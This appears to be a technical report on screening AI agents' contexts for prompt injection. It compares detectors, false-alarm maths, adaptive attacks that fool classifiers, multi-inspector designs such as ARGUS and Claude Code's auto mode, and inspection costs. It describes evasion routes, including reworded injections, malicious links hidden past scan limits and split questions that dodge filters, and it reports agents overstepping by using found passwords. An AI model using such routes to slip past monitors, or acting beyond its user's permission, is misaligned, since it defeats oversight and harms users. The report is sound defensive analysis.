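The training data explains much of this. PIGuard's developers trained it on 1,116 BIPIA inputs. Liu left the attacks in those inputs out of the test, but the same researchers had written the remaining attacks in the same style and placed them in the same kinds of text. PIGuard's training data also included 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts rather than inside tool outputs. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs with attacks from its training data and 55.8% of those with other attacks, so training on an attack's text didn't help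 it detect that attack inside tool outputs. Horizon-Labs was the best detector on both agent benchmarks. Its developers trained it on documents and tool responses with planted instructions. Liu searched five of its training sets and found no text from the benchmarks' attacks.

Detector accuracy also depends on how the harness presents the text. When Liu removed the field names from AgentDojo's records, PIGuard's false-positive rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, and it caught about as many injections as before. Another detector, Sheltron, accepts a marker for where a text came from. Marking the τ-bench outputs as tool results instead of "other" reduced its false-positive rate from 85.6% to 4.4%. A harness that keeps provenance labels can supply this marker without extra work. Neither change made a weak detector effective, however. With the field names removed, PIGuard still caught only 3.0% of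 AgentDojo's injections at the 1% threshold.

Some injections leave no readable instruction for a text detector to find. *DriftNet* (2026) presents a detector that reads the record of a whole agent run, including the model's own steps. The detector missed 12 attacks and raised 14 false alarms in 1,722 runs from the paper's own benchmark. In nine of the 12 misses, the tool result that supposedly carried the injection contained no readable instruction and looked like routine output. In most of the misses, only one or two steps went wrong.

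### False alarms over a whole ticket

The 216,000 tokens of the support agent's last context make 422 segments of 512 tokens. If a detector flags a share *p* of harmless segments and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags something in a harmless ticket is

1 − (1 − *p*)^422

If the detector wrongly flags a share *p* of harmless segments, the chance of at least one false alarm on a harmless ticket is 34% when *p* is 0.1%. At 1%, the rate Liu used to compare detectors, it is 99%. To stop no more than one harmless ticket in 100, the detector could flag only about one harmless segment in 42,000. Rereading old segments at each call adds few alarms as long as the segment boundaries don't move, because a classifier gives the same text the same score.

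The formula can somewhat overstate how many tasks false alarms stop, because errors are not fully independent. The AgentDojo tasks have about 3.5 tool outputs each, and in Liu's results Protect AI v2 and PIGuard each flagged about 30% of the harmless outputs. Independent errors would have stopped about 70% of tasks. Protect AI v2 stopped 69%, but PIGuard stopped 60% because more of its false alarms fell in the same tasks.

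A detector's false-positive rate on short passages can understate its rate on long contexts. Prompt Guard 2 flagged 0.1% to 0.3% of ordinary passages in Liu's tests, depending on the version. At those rates, it should flag 4% to 11% of harmless 20,000-token documents, which have 40 segments each. In LongPIBench, it flagged between 41% and 95% of harmless documents. The two studies used different texts and may have run the detector differently, so an operator can't predict the rate on long contexts from the rate on short passages.

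Even the best detectors are more likely to raise a false alarm on tasks with more steps. Horizon-Labs flagged 0.7% of harmless τ-bench tool outputs and stopped 1.6% of tasks, which had about two outputs each. The support ticket has 49 outputs, and at the same rate a harmless ticket of that length would have a 29% chance of at least one false alarm. Wolf Defender flagged none of the 1,533 outputs, but that result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 0.25%, which would mean at least one false alarm in up to 12% of such tickets.

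Most tickets contain no attack, which makes the alarms even less informative. If *a* is the share of tickets with an attack, *d* the share of those attacks that the detector catches, and *f* the share of harmless tickets in which it raises an alarm, then

share of alarms that are real = *d* × *a* / (*d* × *a* + *f* × (1 − *a*))

Suppose one ticket in 1,000 contains an injection and the detector catches 85% of them. Among 100,000 tickets, it catches 85 attacks, and the number of false alarms depends on its rate per segment:

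| False-positive rate per segment | Harmless tickets with an alarm | False alarms in 100,000 tickets | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 98,500 | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | 34% | 34,400 | 0.25% |
| 0.01% | 4.1% | 4,100 | 2% |
| 0.001% | 0.42% | 420 | 17% |

At 0.1%, employees would review about 400 alarms for each real attack, and they would probably start approving them without reading them. The table overstates the detector's performance, because a threshold strict enough for the lower rows would also miss more attacks.

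The retailer can reduce the damage from false alarms by choosing a milder response. If an alarm stops the ticket, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per segment stops a third of all harmless tickets. If the harness only quarantines the flagged segment, the agent loses an average of 0.1% of its harmless context. But the lost text will tend to look like instructions, such as a return procedure in a help article, and the agent may need it.

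### Attackers who adapt

The detection rates in LongPIBench and Liu's study come from fixed attacks that the researchers did not adjust to each detector. A real attacker can revise an injection that fails. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks revised this way. The original papers had reported attack success close to zero for most of them. Four of the 12 defences were detectors that screen text for a separate model. An automated search that received the detector's score after each attempt succeeded more than 90% of the time against Protect AI's classifier, Prompt Guard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. Participants in a contest also found 123 injections that worked against detectors at the strictest setting.

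Many of the successful texts read like ordinary business notes, such as a reminder of a company procedure. A threshold strict enough to flag them would bring back the false alarms, because the detector would also flag genuine procedures. Combining several detectors didn't solve the problem either. Nasr et al. still consider detectors useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks, and most of the injections that Google and Khodayari et al. found on public web pages were unsophisticated.

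The search used the detector's score, which a stranger emailing the retailer wouldn't have. But attackers can download many of these classifiers and test injections on a private copy. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested a very simple version of this by having a language model reword each injection four times and keeping the version the detector scored lowest. The detector then missed some attacks it had caught before. Rewording can make an injection too mild to work on the model, so the test counted only versions that still worked. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use a web browser, now includes an attacker that revises its failed injections.

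The AgentWatcher and PISanitizer papers also test each method against attacks adapted to it. At most 9% of the adapted attacks succeeded against AgentWatcher and 4% against PISanitizer, each on a single dataset. These results are encouraging, but researchers seldom attack their own defence as hard as others would, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that resisting strong adaptive attacks remains very difficult.

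Attackers also improve as models do. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a Google DeepMind report from November 2026, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues used 16 agents that shared notes while searching for injections that worked. The agents had up to 320 attempts at each of 100 scenarios, and always tried to trigger a harmless tool call unrelated to the user's task. Gemini 4 Argon, the most resistant of the seven models tested, resisted every attempt in 66 scenarios, while the other six did so in between 1 and 10. Gemini 4 Argon had resisted almost every attack when the attackers were weaker models.

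For the main experiments, the researchers turned off the separate defences that Google runs around its models, so the results measure only the models. In a smaller test, they left those defences on for an older model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, and used a weaker attacker and AgentDojo's openly malicious goals. The attacker succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios, with at most 25 attempts at each. The two tests differ in too many ways to attribute the difference in results to the detectors.

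Gemini 4 Argon resisted in 87 scenarios when the attackers had 150 attempts, compared with 66 when they had the full 320. A retailer that logs each alarm could limit attempts by blocking a sender whose emails keep triggering it, long before the 150th email. This doesn't work against an attacker who has rehearsed elsewhere with the same model and detector and needs to send only one email.

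## Should the inspector read everything the model reads?

Suppose the delivery firm's email contains the sentence "please refund this customer in full". The firm might reasonably write that on a ticket about a damaged order, but it would be suspicious on a ticket about a change of address. A detector that reads only the email gives the sentence the same score in both cases. To tell them apart, an inspector needs the customer's request, and perhaps the retailer's instructions and the order record.

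An inspector that can weigh the full context is a language model too, so whoever wrote the email can aim the text at both the inspector and the agent. An argument that convinces one model that a refund is due may convince the other. Exact rules don't have this weakness, so the dilemma concerns rules that need judgement, such as one that depends on whether the user authorised an action.

OpenAI and Anthropic show the reviewers for their coding agents different parts of the context. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a reviewer for Codex that decides whether the agent may go beyond its normal limits. This reviewer reads the user's messages, the agent's visible remarks, and the relevant tool calls and their outputs. Anthropic's equivalent for Claude Code reads the user's messages and the tool calls, but not the tool outputs.

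### Injections that only the task exposes

Some requests require the agent to look up the details. "Pay my latest electricity bill" gives no amount or account, so the agent has to read the bill and act on it. In *ARGUS*, Weng, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied injections written for such tasks. An attacker who can alter the bill might add a note asking for a second payment to another account as a service charge.

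A rule that restricts the agent to the tools its task needs would permit the theft, because both payments use the same tool. A rule against acting on outside text, like the integrity labels in FIDES, would stop the theft but also the bill payment. ARGUS instead tries to establish which passages led to the action:

1. At the start, it records the system prompt and the user's request as benign. A model also derives three limits from the request, which later keep the agent to the task the user set.
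2. When new text enters the context, a model divides it into passages and labels each one benign or anomalous. If the passage alone doesn't settle the matter, the model follows the record back to whatever led the agent to fetch the text.
3. When the agent proposes an action that changes something, such as a payment, a model looks for the passages that support each argument, here the account and the amount.
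4. If any argument rests on an anomalous passage, another check asks whether the benign passages alone would support it.
5. A final check compares the whole action with the limits from the first step.

If the action fails a check, ARGUS blocks it and tells the agent what to verify before trying again. For example, if the note on the bill cites a compliance policy that the agent has never looked up, ARGUS labels the claim anomalous and blocks the second payment, but the agent can still pay the real bill. ARGUS leaves anomalous passages in the context because deleting them in early trials made the agent complete fewer tasks, so the agent's model still reads the attacker's note. ARGUS labels text before the next model call but enforces its policy only when the agent proposes an action.

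Weng and colleagues built a benchmark of 40 tasks in banking, travel, office work and Slack messaging, and attacked each task in eight ways. ARGUS reduced the share of these 320 attacks that succeeded from 28.8% to 3.8%. When there was no attack, the agent completed 87.5% of the tasks with ARGUS and 92.5% with no defence, a difference of two tasks. Only one of the eight other defences let fewer attacks through, and with it the agent completed just 65% of the tasks when there was no attack. Under attack, however, the agent with ARGUS completed only 34.1% of the users' tasks, slightly fewer than with no defence.

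The model that labels passages is the component most exposed to hostile text and also the most important. When the researchers removed it and treated all text as benign, attack success rose to 25.0%. They also gave the benchmark's builders full knowledge of ARGUS, including its prompts and its reasons for rejecting each earlier attack, and asked them to rewrite the attacks. Overall success rose only to 5.9%, but success for instructions hidden in messages between agents rose from 2.5% to 15.0%.

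This is limited evidence that an inspector can read hostile text without being easily misled. The researchers ran each rewritten attack once, whereas Nasr and colleagues defeated most of the detectors they tested with an automated search that kept revising its attempts. The agent and ARGUS both ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. ARGUS also can't detect a forged bill, because all the evidence in the context then supports paying the wrong account.

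### Authorised work that looks dangerous

An inspector also needs context to recognise harmless work. Snowflake, a cloud data company, built a detector that reads the ordered record of an agent's session and looks for people misusing agents for cyberattacks or other unauthorised work. Reviewers then examined 610 sessions from inside the company that it had flagged:

| Reviewers' finding | Sessions |
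|---|---|
| Authorised engineering or security work | 561 |
| Confirmed detection | 21 |
| Candidate detection | 2 |
| More context needed | 26 |

There were about 27 authorised sessions for each confirmed attack. Much of the authorised work used the same techniques as an attack, such as checking permissions or reviewing a system's defences. The reviewers cleared it by comparing the original request, the agent's actions, evidence of authorisation and the outcome. They couldn't have learned from a single prompt who had set the objective or whether anything harmful had happened.

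However, the detector had already read the sequence of events, and 92% of its alarms were still on authorised work. Some of the deciding evidence may be outside the session, such as a work order asking an engineer to test a server. Snowflake warns against treating the figures as accuracy in production. They cover only flagged sessions, so they can't be used to calculate the false-positive rate or the number of missed attacks.

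Snowflake also keeps some text from the inspector. Before its model reads a session, code replaces identities with aliases and removes sensitive data. If a final scan finds anything the code missed, the whole session fails and the model receives none of it.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code used to require users to approve most commands and file changes by hand, and they accepted 93% of the requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes an automatic replacement with two inspectors that read different things.

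The first, a probe, scans each tool result before it enters the agent's context. If the text looks like an injection, the probe adds a warning, and the model reads the warning along with the text. The second, a classifier then built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, judges proposed actions such as shell commands and web requests. It receives the user's messages and the tool calls. Code removes the tool results, where injections usually arrive. It also removes the agent's own remarks, because they might persuade the classifier that a risky action is safe.

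The classifier works in two stages. The first produces a single yes or no and is instructed to "err on the side of blocking". The second runs only on actions the first has flagged, reading the same input and reasoning at length before deciding. It can therefore withdraw alarms but can't add any, which reduces false positives and increases misses.

| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
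|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

In an overeager action, the agent pursues the user's goal but goes beyond what the user would approve, such as by using a password it happens to find. The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, asking the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) doesn't give it permission to overwrite the project's history.

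False alarms do less damage in Claude Code than in a system that stops the task, because Claude Code tells the agent why it refused an action and the agent then looks for a safer way. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user.

Anthropic also tried giving the classifier the agent's remarks and the tool results, but it then performed worse on the overeager actions, perhaps because a shorter record is easier to read and gives the agent less room to influence the decision. A version that read only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for, so the user's messages seem worth including.

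Anthropic gives no figures for these comparisons. The comparisons also used the set of overeager actions, which come from the agent's own poor judgement rather than planted text, so they don't measure how often hostile text would mislead a classifier that read it.

Other research supports the explanation about length. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven monitors on agent sessions of up to 64 turns. Two were nearly perfect on short sessions but barely better than chance on long ones, a drop that their short-session scores did not predict. Organising a long record can help the inspector. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026), monitors did better in most settings when software arranged the record around the agent's behaviour and the evidence for it, though the benefit varied between models and tasks.

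### The figures since auto mode became the default

Anthropic made auto mode the default on several subscription plans in August 2026, and according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), newer versions start in it on every plan. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the change with a study of 1,053 paid testers, in which researchers replaced one permission request per session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, and auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they were working in a test environment, not on their own projects.

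Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so part of the gap may come from differences in their work.

In the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval requests. But he points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and he wants more independent confirmation of the prompt injection results.

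Those results come from Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator that Anthropic commissioned. It ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. But Anthropic's latest models also resisted nearly every attempt without auto mode, with only 0.09% succeeding on average, so the test gives little information about the probe or the classifier.

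The Codex results are more informative about a reviewer that reads tool outputs. With GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% of attempts succeeded under full access and 5.83% under Auto-review. Auto-review stopped about seven in ten of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, even though it reads tool outputs. The two products use different models, so the test can't settle which reviewer is given the better input. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the comparison.

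### A value without a source

A classifier that receives no tool results can't tell where a value came from. In Anthropic's example, the agent acts on "job abc123", which the user never mentioned. The agent may have found the job by searching or made up the name, and the tool call would look the same either way. Anthropic accepts this limitation to make the classifier more resistant to injections. It argues that the classifier rarely needs tool results because, for example, sending stored passwords to an outside address is wrong even if a file tells the agent to do it.

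That argument holds when the action is wrong on its face, but the electricity payment isn't. A classifier that read the user's request and the proposed transfer, but not the bill, couldn't tell the supplier's account from a thief's. The retailer's classifier could check that the customer had asked for a refund, but not whether $450 was the price of the order.

Delegation causes the same problem. When Claude Code's main agent delegates a task to a second agent, the main agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message in the second agent's record, so everything in the task looks authorised. Anthropic therefore runs the classifier at delegation, while it is still clear that the user didn't write the instruction. It runs the classifier again on the second agent's actions before the result comes back, in case that agent has read an injection. If the second check finds a problem, it only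 adds a warning to the result.

Vague requests are a harder test than clear ones. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code's auto mode on requests whose goal was clear but whose target, scope or risk was not. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that it should have stopped. Only 160 of the 253 actions reached the classifier, because Claude Code allows edits to a project's own files without a check. Among those 160, the classifier missed 70.3% of the dangerous actions and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. The test dates from April, before Anthropic's later improvements, and the researchers deliberately chose difficult requests. Such requests leave out facts that the classifier needs. Tool results, such as a list of who owns which job, might supply those facts, but Anthropic removes them from the classifier's input.

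### Looking up facts

The inspector can get some of these facts without reading text strangers wrote. In a two-week trial, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the classifier with synthetic dangerous actions. Anthropic then improved it, mainly by giving it more facts about the agent's surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public or contains unsaved work. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never received, the improved classifier caught about half of those the original had missed and missed about 2% of those the original had caught.

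Code can look up these facts itself. An outsider has much less opportunity to influence the inspector through a field that contains only "public" or "private" than through a web page. Codex's reviewer can also run its own read-only checks to fill gaps, though OpenAI notes that it rarely does.

Sometimes the deciding fact isn't anywhere in the agent's context. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built 102 tasks in which an ordinary request runs a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task has a harmless twin with the same request and the same command, and only the code inside the tool differs. Their system, CAPER, runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace, records what happens, and gives a model a short report of the effects before deciding whether to keep them. They varied what that model received:

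| What the model received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The command alone | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| The full dialogue | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The full dialogue and the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| The command and the observed effects | 1.0% | 0% |

Observing the effects made the model better at telling the two kinds of task apart, whereas reading more of the dialogue only made it stricter. In these tasks, the damage is always to a file that the request doesn't mention, so the dialogue adds little once the effects are known. The dialogue matters more in ordinary work, where a user may well want a file deleted.

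Wu and colleagues also ran Claude Code's auto mode on these tasks, with GPT-5.6 Luna in place of Anthropic's classifier model, and 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. Willison similarly worries that a package's instructions might tell the agent to fetch files with a helper program that steals data, and that the command to run it would look routine.

### Several inspectors with different views

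These cases suggest dividing the work, so that no single model has to read everything and also give the final permission. For the retailer's support agent, the division might look like this:

| Inspector | What it reads | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary code | The whole context | Whether the refund rule is present, whether there are card numbers to mask, and what the labels permit |
| Injection detector | Each outside text, as it arrives | Whether to quarantine the text |
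| Authorisation judge | The customer's request, the proposed action, and facts that code has looked up, such as the price paid | Whether the customer may have this refund |
| Source checker | The passages that supplied the action's values | Whether trustworthy evidence supports those values |

Only the code reads the whole context, and hostile wording can't affect its decisions. The authorisation judge never reads the delivery firm's email. The source checker does, so an attacker may mislead it. The harness can limit the damage by requiring every inspector to agree. A deceived source checker then fails to object, but it can't overrule the judge or the code.

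Google's Chrome browser divides the work similarly. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a model that approves or vetoes each of the browser agent's actions after reading only a description of the action, never the raw web page. A separate classifier checks every page for injections while the agent's model reads it, and can block actions based on that page. Fixed rules restrict the web addresses the agent may construct, since an address can carry private data. Google has published no error rates for this design, so Chrome is evidence that the design is practical, but not that it works better than one inspector with a full view.

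The individual parts are better supported by evidence than the combination. ARGUS measured the benefit of tracing values to their sources, and Anthropic found that its classifier did better when it read less of the context. No published test compares a set of inspectors like this one with a single model that reads everything, using the same agent and the same attacks.

The detector and the judge together probably miss more injections than multiplying their miss rates suggests. If the detector misses 15 injections in 100 and the judge misses 20, together they would miss only three if their errors were independent. But an injection that reads like a routine business note is likely to ask for a routine-looking action too, so their errors are probably correlated. Nasr and colleagues found that combining detectors didn't stop attackers who adapted, although those detectors all read the same text.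 Adding inspectors also increases false alarms. Four inspectors that each wrongly stop 1% of harmless tickets would together stop nearly 4% if their errors were independent.

ARGUS, FIDES and Claude Code's auto mode all trust the user, but the retailer's customer may be lying about the damage. The authorisation judge should therefore treat the customer's messages as evidence of what they want, and rely on the retailer's own records for what they are entitled to.

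## What does inspection cost in time and money, and how can the cost be cut?

Each of those inspectors costs the retailer money for the text it reads and makes the agent wait before continuing. The expense and the delay both depend mostly on whether the inspector rereads the whole context every time or reads only what is new.

### The bill for one support ticket

Suppose a task has *n* model calls, the first context has *L* tokens, and each later call adds *d* tokens. Over the whole task, the inspector reads

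- *nL* + *dn*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens if it reads the whole context before every call
- *L* + *d*(*n* − 1) tokens if it reads each piece of text once.

For the support ticket, *n* is 50, *L* is 20,000 and *d* is 4,000. The whole-context inspector reads 5.9 million tokens, about 27 times as many as the 216,000 read by the inspector that reads each piece once. The ratio rises on longer tasks because the first formula grows with the square of *n*. If the ticket took 100 calls, the totals would be 21.8 million and 416,000, a ratio of 52.

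The table converts these totals into money and seconds for three inspectors.

| Inspector | Whole context before every call | New text only |
|---|---|---|
| Small classifier on the retailer's own processors | $0.06–0.26, 4–15 minutes | Under $0.01, 8–34 seconds |
| Small language model as a judge | $5.90, 10–40 seconds or more | $0.22, 10–40 seconds |
| AWS's content filters | $3.54, at least 2 minutes | $0.13, at least 4 seconds |

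The table's delays for the classifier and the judge come from inDepth.dev's tutorial *Building Model Armor*, which estimates 5 to 20 milliseconds for a classifier on an ordinary processor and 200 to 800 milliseconds for a call to a judge. The tutorial's code cuts each text to its first 512 characters, about 128 tokens, so the table divides the context into pieces of that size. The retailer could shorten the wait by checking many pieces at once on several processors. The judge's delay is for short chat messages, and a model would take longer to read 200,000 tokens. The table assumes round prices of $1 per hour for the processors and $1 per million tokens for the judge.

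AWS charges for its content filters, including one for prompt attacks, per text unit of up to 1,000 characters, or roughly 250 tokens. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%* (2024) put the price at $0.15 per 1,000 units, and Tech Jack Solutions' *What Is Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* still listed that price in May 2026. Each further filter adds its own charge. At the prices for AWS's European cloud in *Amazon Bedrock pricing*, content filters and a filter for personal information would together cost €10.18 for the ticket with full rescanning and €0.37 without it. Filters that only match words or patterns are free, so using one to search for card numbers adds no charge.

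The judge's $5.90 cost includes full price for text it has already read. Prompt caching lets a provider reuse its computation on the unchanged beginning of a context, usually at a discount. If the judge's question comes after the history, each check needs new computation only for the latest 4,000 tokens and the question. At a tenth of the normal price for cached tokens, full rescanning would cost about $0.78 per ticket, less than four times the cost of reading only the new text. The discount is available only to an inspector that reads the context as one growing text, so it doesn't apply to a classifier or to AWS's text units.

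### Limits on size and speed

A cloud service also limits how fast a customer can send text. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock endpoints and quotas*, an account can check 200 text units per second with the content filters in AWS's two largest US regions and 25 in many others, unless AWS agrees to raise the limit. Rescanning everything for one support ticket takes 23,600 units, which would use the account's full quota for 118 seconds at the higher limit. The retailer could therefore handle about 30 tickets an hour at the higher limit and 4 at the lower one. Sending only new text would raise those figures to about 830 and 100.

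Each request also has a size limit. In March 2026, a contributor to LiteLLM (2026), a widely used open-source gateway, proposed code to split any request to AWS's guardrails above 25,000 characters, because AWS was rejecting them with an error that normally means "too many requests". The support ticket's first context has about 80,000 characters, so it needs four requests, and the last needs 35. A gateway that doesn't split the text and fails open on this error would leave every context in the ticket unchecked. For AWS's newer guardrail interface, AWS's *Quotas* lists a limit of 1,500 requests a minute. AWS can refuse a sudden burst of requests even below that limit, for instance when a sale brings in many tickets at once. It recommends spreading requests out and waiting longer after each failed attempt.

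Google's Model Armor checks up to 65,536 tokens for injections and up to about 130,000 for sensitive data. According to Google Cloud, if a text is over a filter's limit and the filter finds nothing, Model Armor returns `EXECUTION_SKIPPED` instead of `NO_MATCH_FOUND`. The support ticket passes the injection limit at its 13th call and the sensitive-data limit at its 29th. If the retailer's code looked only for a reported match, it would treat 38 of the 50 calls as clean even though the injection filter had not finished checking them. Model Armor also skips files larger than 4 megabytes and scans only the first 256 web addresses, so an attacker could hide a malicious link after 256 harmless ones.

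Splitting the context into pieces below the limit solves most of this. Model Armor allows 1,200 requests a minute, and inspecting the split contexts of one ticket takes 115 requests, so the retailer could handle about ten tickets a minute. An operator considering another service, such as Microsoft's Prompt Shields, should check how much text it accepts and what it returns when the text is too long.

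### Storing verdicts

An inspector can avoid rereading old text by storing its verdict on each piece with the piece's fingerprint. Before each call, code fingerprints every piece and sends the inspector only the pieces it hasn't seen. The inspector can also reuse its verdicts on the retailer's instructions and tool definitions for other tickets, which saves 15,000 of the 216,000 tokens after the first ticket.

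The same words can be harmless in a product page and dangerous in a system message, so each stored verdict should include the text's role and provenance label as well as its fingerprint. It should also include the versions of the policy and the inspector. The inspector's version is harder to track with a hosted service. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* says that AWS periodically updates the models behind its filters without any action from the customer, so a verdict from last month may have come from a model that has since been replaced. The operator can set an expiry date on verdicts, but inspecting the same text again takes more time and money.

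Skipping segments that have already been inspected loses almost nothing with a small classifier, which would give them the same scores again. However, a judge that could have read the whole context can no longer connect one segment with another.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who got past Anthropic's earlier safety filters by splitting a forbidden question across harmless functions in a program and having the model put it together. The researchers found that these attacks often became easier to detect once the model had started to answer, because the answer contained the reassembled pieces. Reading the whole context before the call may therefore not catch them either.

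There are compromises between reading everything and reading only what is new:

| What the inspector reads | Tokens per ticket | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Whole context at every call | 5,900,000 | Only its own errors of judgement |
| New text, and the whole context at every tenth call | 876,000 | Nothing for good, but it may find a combination nine calls late |
| New text with the 8,000 tokens before it | 608,000 | Combinations of pieces further apart |
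| New text only | 216,000 | Any combination of separate pieces |

A nine-call delay could be too long if the agent issues a refund in the meantime, so the retailer might also run a full check just before any refund.

### Cheap screening before a costly review

In staged checking, a cheap inspector reads everything and passes only suspicious items to an expensive one. If the first stage costs *c*₁ per item, the second costs *c*₂, and the first escalates a share *e* of items, the average cost is

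*c*₁ + *e* × *c*₂

Anthropic built a system like this to block jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to break its safety rules, in this case to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The first-stage classifier cost about a third as much as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic to it. With *c*₂ set to 1, the formula gives 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, so the two stages together cost less than half as much as running the second on all traffic. The first stage accounts for about 77% of that total, as Cunningham and colleagues report, so most of the possible savings would come from making it cheaper.

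That is what Anthropic did next. It replaced the first stage with a probe, a tiny classifier that reads the model's internal state. The researchers compared four generations of the system, paying people to break each one:

| System | Computing cost (first system = 100) | Serious breaks per 1,000 attempts | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on input and output | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
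| One classifier that reads the answer together with the input | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with a probe first | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Staging saves less than the table suggests, because a newer, more efficient second-stage classifier cut the cost to a third on its own. The security figures are based on few events. The last system's rate comes from one serious break in about 198,000 attempts, and the two-stage system's rate comes from five serious breaks. Experts outside the paid programme also found ways to get detailed answers to all the forbidden questions from the two-stage system, though this took considerable effort and automated tools. None of these tests covered prompt injection.

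The operator should set the first stage to err toward false alarms, as in Claude Code's auto mode, because the second stage checks only what the first one flags. In another design, the first stage decides the clear cases itself, whether safe or harmful, and escalates only the uncertain ones. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested this design on prompts that might be asking for help with cyberattacks. A probe decided most cases and passed about 8% to Gemini 2.5 Flash, Google's smaller model at the time. The combination made fewer errors than either the probe or Gemini alone, although the margins of error were wide. At another setting, the combination matched or beat Gemini alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost.

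At the retailer, a classifier could scan each new piece and send the whole context to the judge when it flagged something suspicious. If it escalated one call in ten, the judge would process about 590,000 tokens per ticket instead of 5.9 million. Like incremental scanning alone, this would miss a harmful combination of pieces that each look harmless, because the classifier would never send the context to the judge.

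The harness can also decide when to escalate based on the agent's next action. AgentWatcher takes 8.2 seconds per check, so running it 50 times would add almost seven minutes to the ticket. Running it only before one refund and one email would add about 16 seconds. Wang and colleagues suggest using a list of risky tools to decide when to check, and searching only the most recent outside texts when the history becomes long. The check could then miss attacks that use an unlisted tool or come from older text.

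### Probes that reuse the model's own computation

While a model reads a context, it computes thousands of numbers, called activations, for each token. A linear probe computes a score as a weighted sum of some of these numbers, using fixed weights. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many. The model has to read the whole context anyway, so a probe can judge the latest tool result in the context of all 216,000 tokens with almost no extra computation.

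*Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests this on injections in tool results, using eight open-weight models. The probe reads the activations just before the model starts its answer. On workplaces, attacks and agent instructions that were not in their training data, the probes had an AUROC between 0.934 and 0.979. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random attack above a random harmless case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The agents often obeyed the injections even though their activations showed that one was present. When the probe fired, the researchers inserted a short warning at the start of the model's reasoning, which required no second inspector. The attack success rate fell from 34.6% to zero on Qwen3.5-27B and from 47.2% to 2.9% on Qwen3-8B.

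However, the probes may have learned something easier than recognising injections. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, trained probes in the same way on six models. In the usual test, attacks arrive at predictable points in the conversation and make the tool result longer. A simple formula that used only position in the conversation and text length, without access to the model, scored between 0.91 and 0.98. They then compared each attack with the same moment of the same task without the injection. At the default threshold, the probes flagged 80% of these harmless moments. The probes also flagged 98% of harmless notices laid out like the attack.

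Adding such harmless cases to the training data reduced those figures to 17% and 11%. The researchers calculated what the false alarms cost, assuming that a second inspector needs one second per item and that 1% of tool results contain an attack:

| Probe, at the default threshold | Second checks per million tool results | Time for those checks |
|---|---|---|
| Usual training | 315,000 | 88 hours |
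| Training with matched harmless cases | 74,000 | 21 hours |

For the support ticket's 49 tool results, this would add about 15 seconds with the usual probe and 4 with the improved one. A stricter threshold removes most of this difference in delay. When Kale and Vishwanath set the threshold to flag 1% of normal tool results, the two probes needed about the same number of second checks. The improved probe caught 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, and the usual one caught 79%. In applications that neither probe had been trained on, they caught 82% and 80%.

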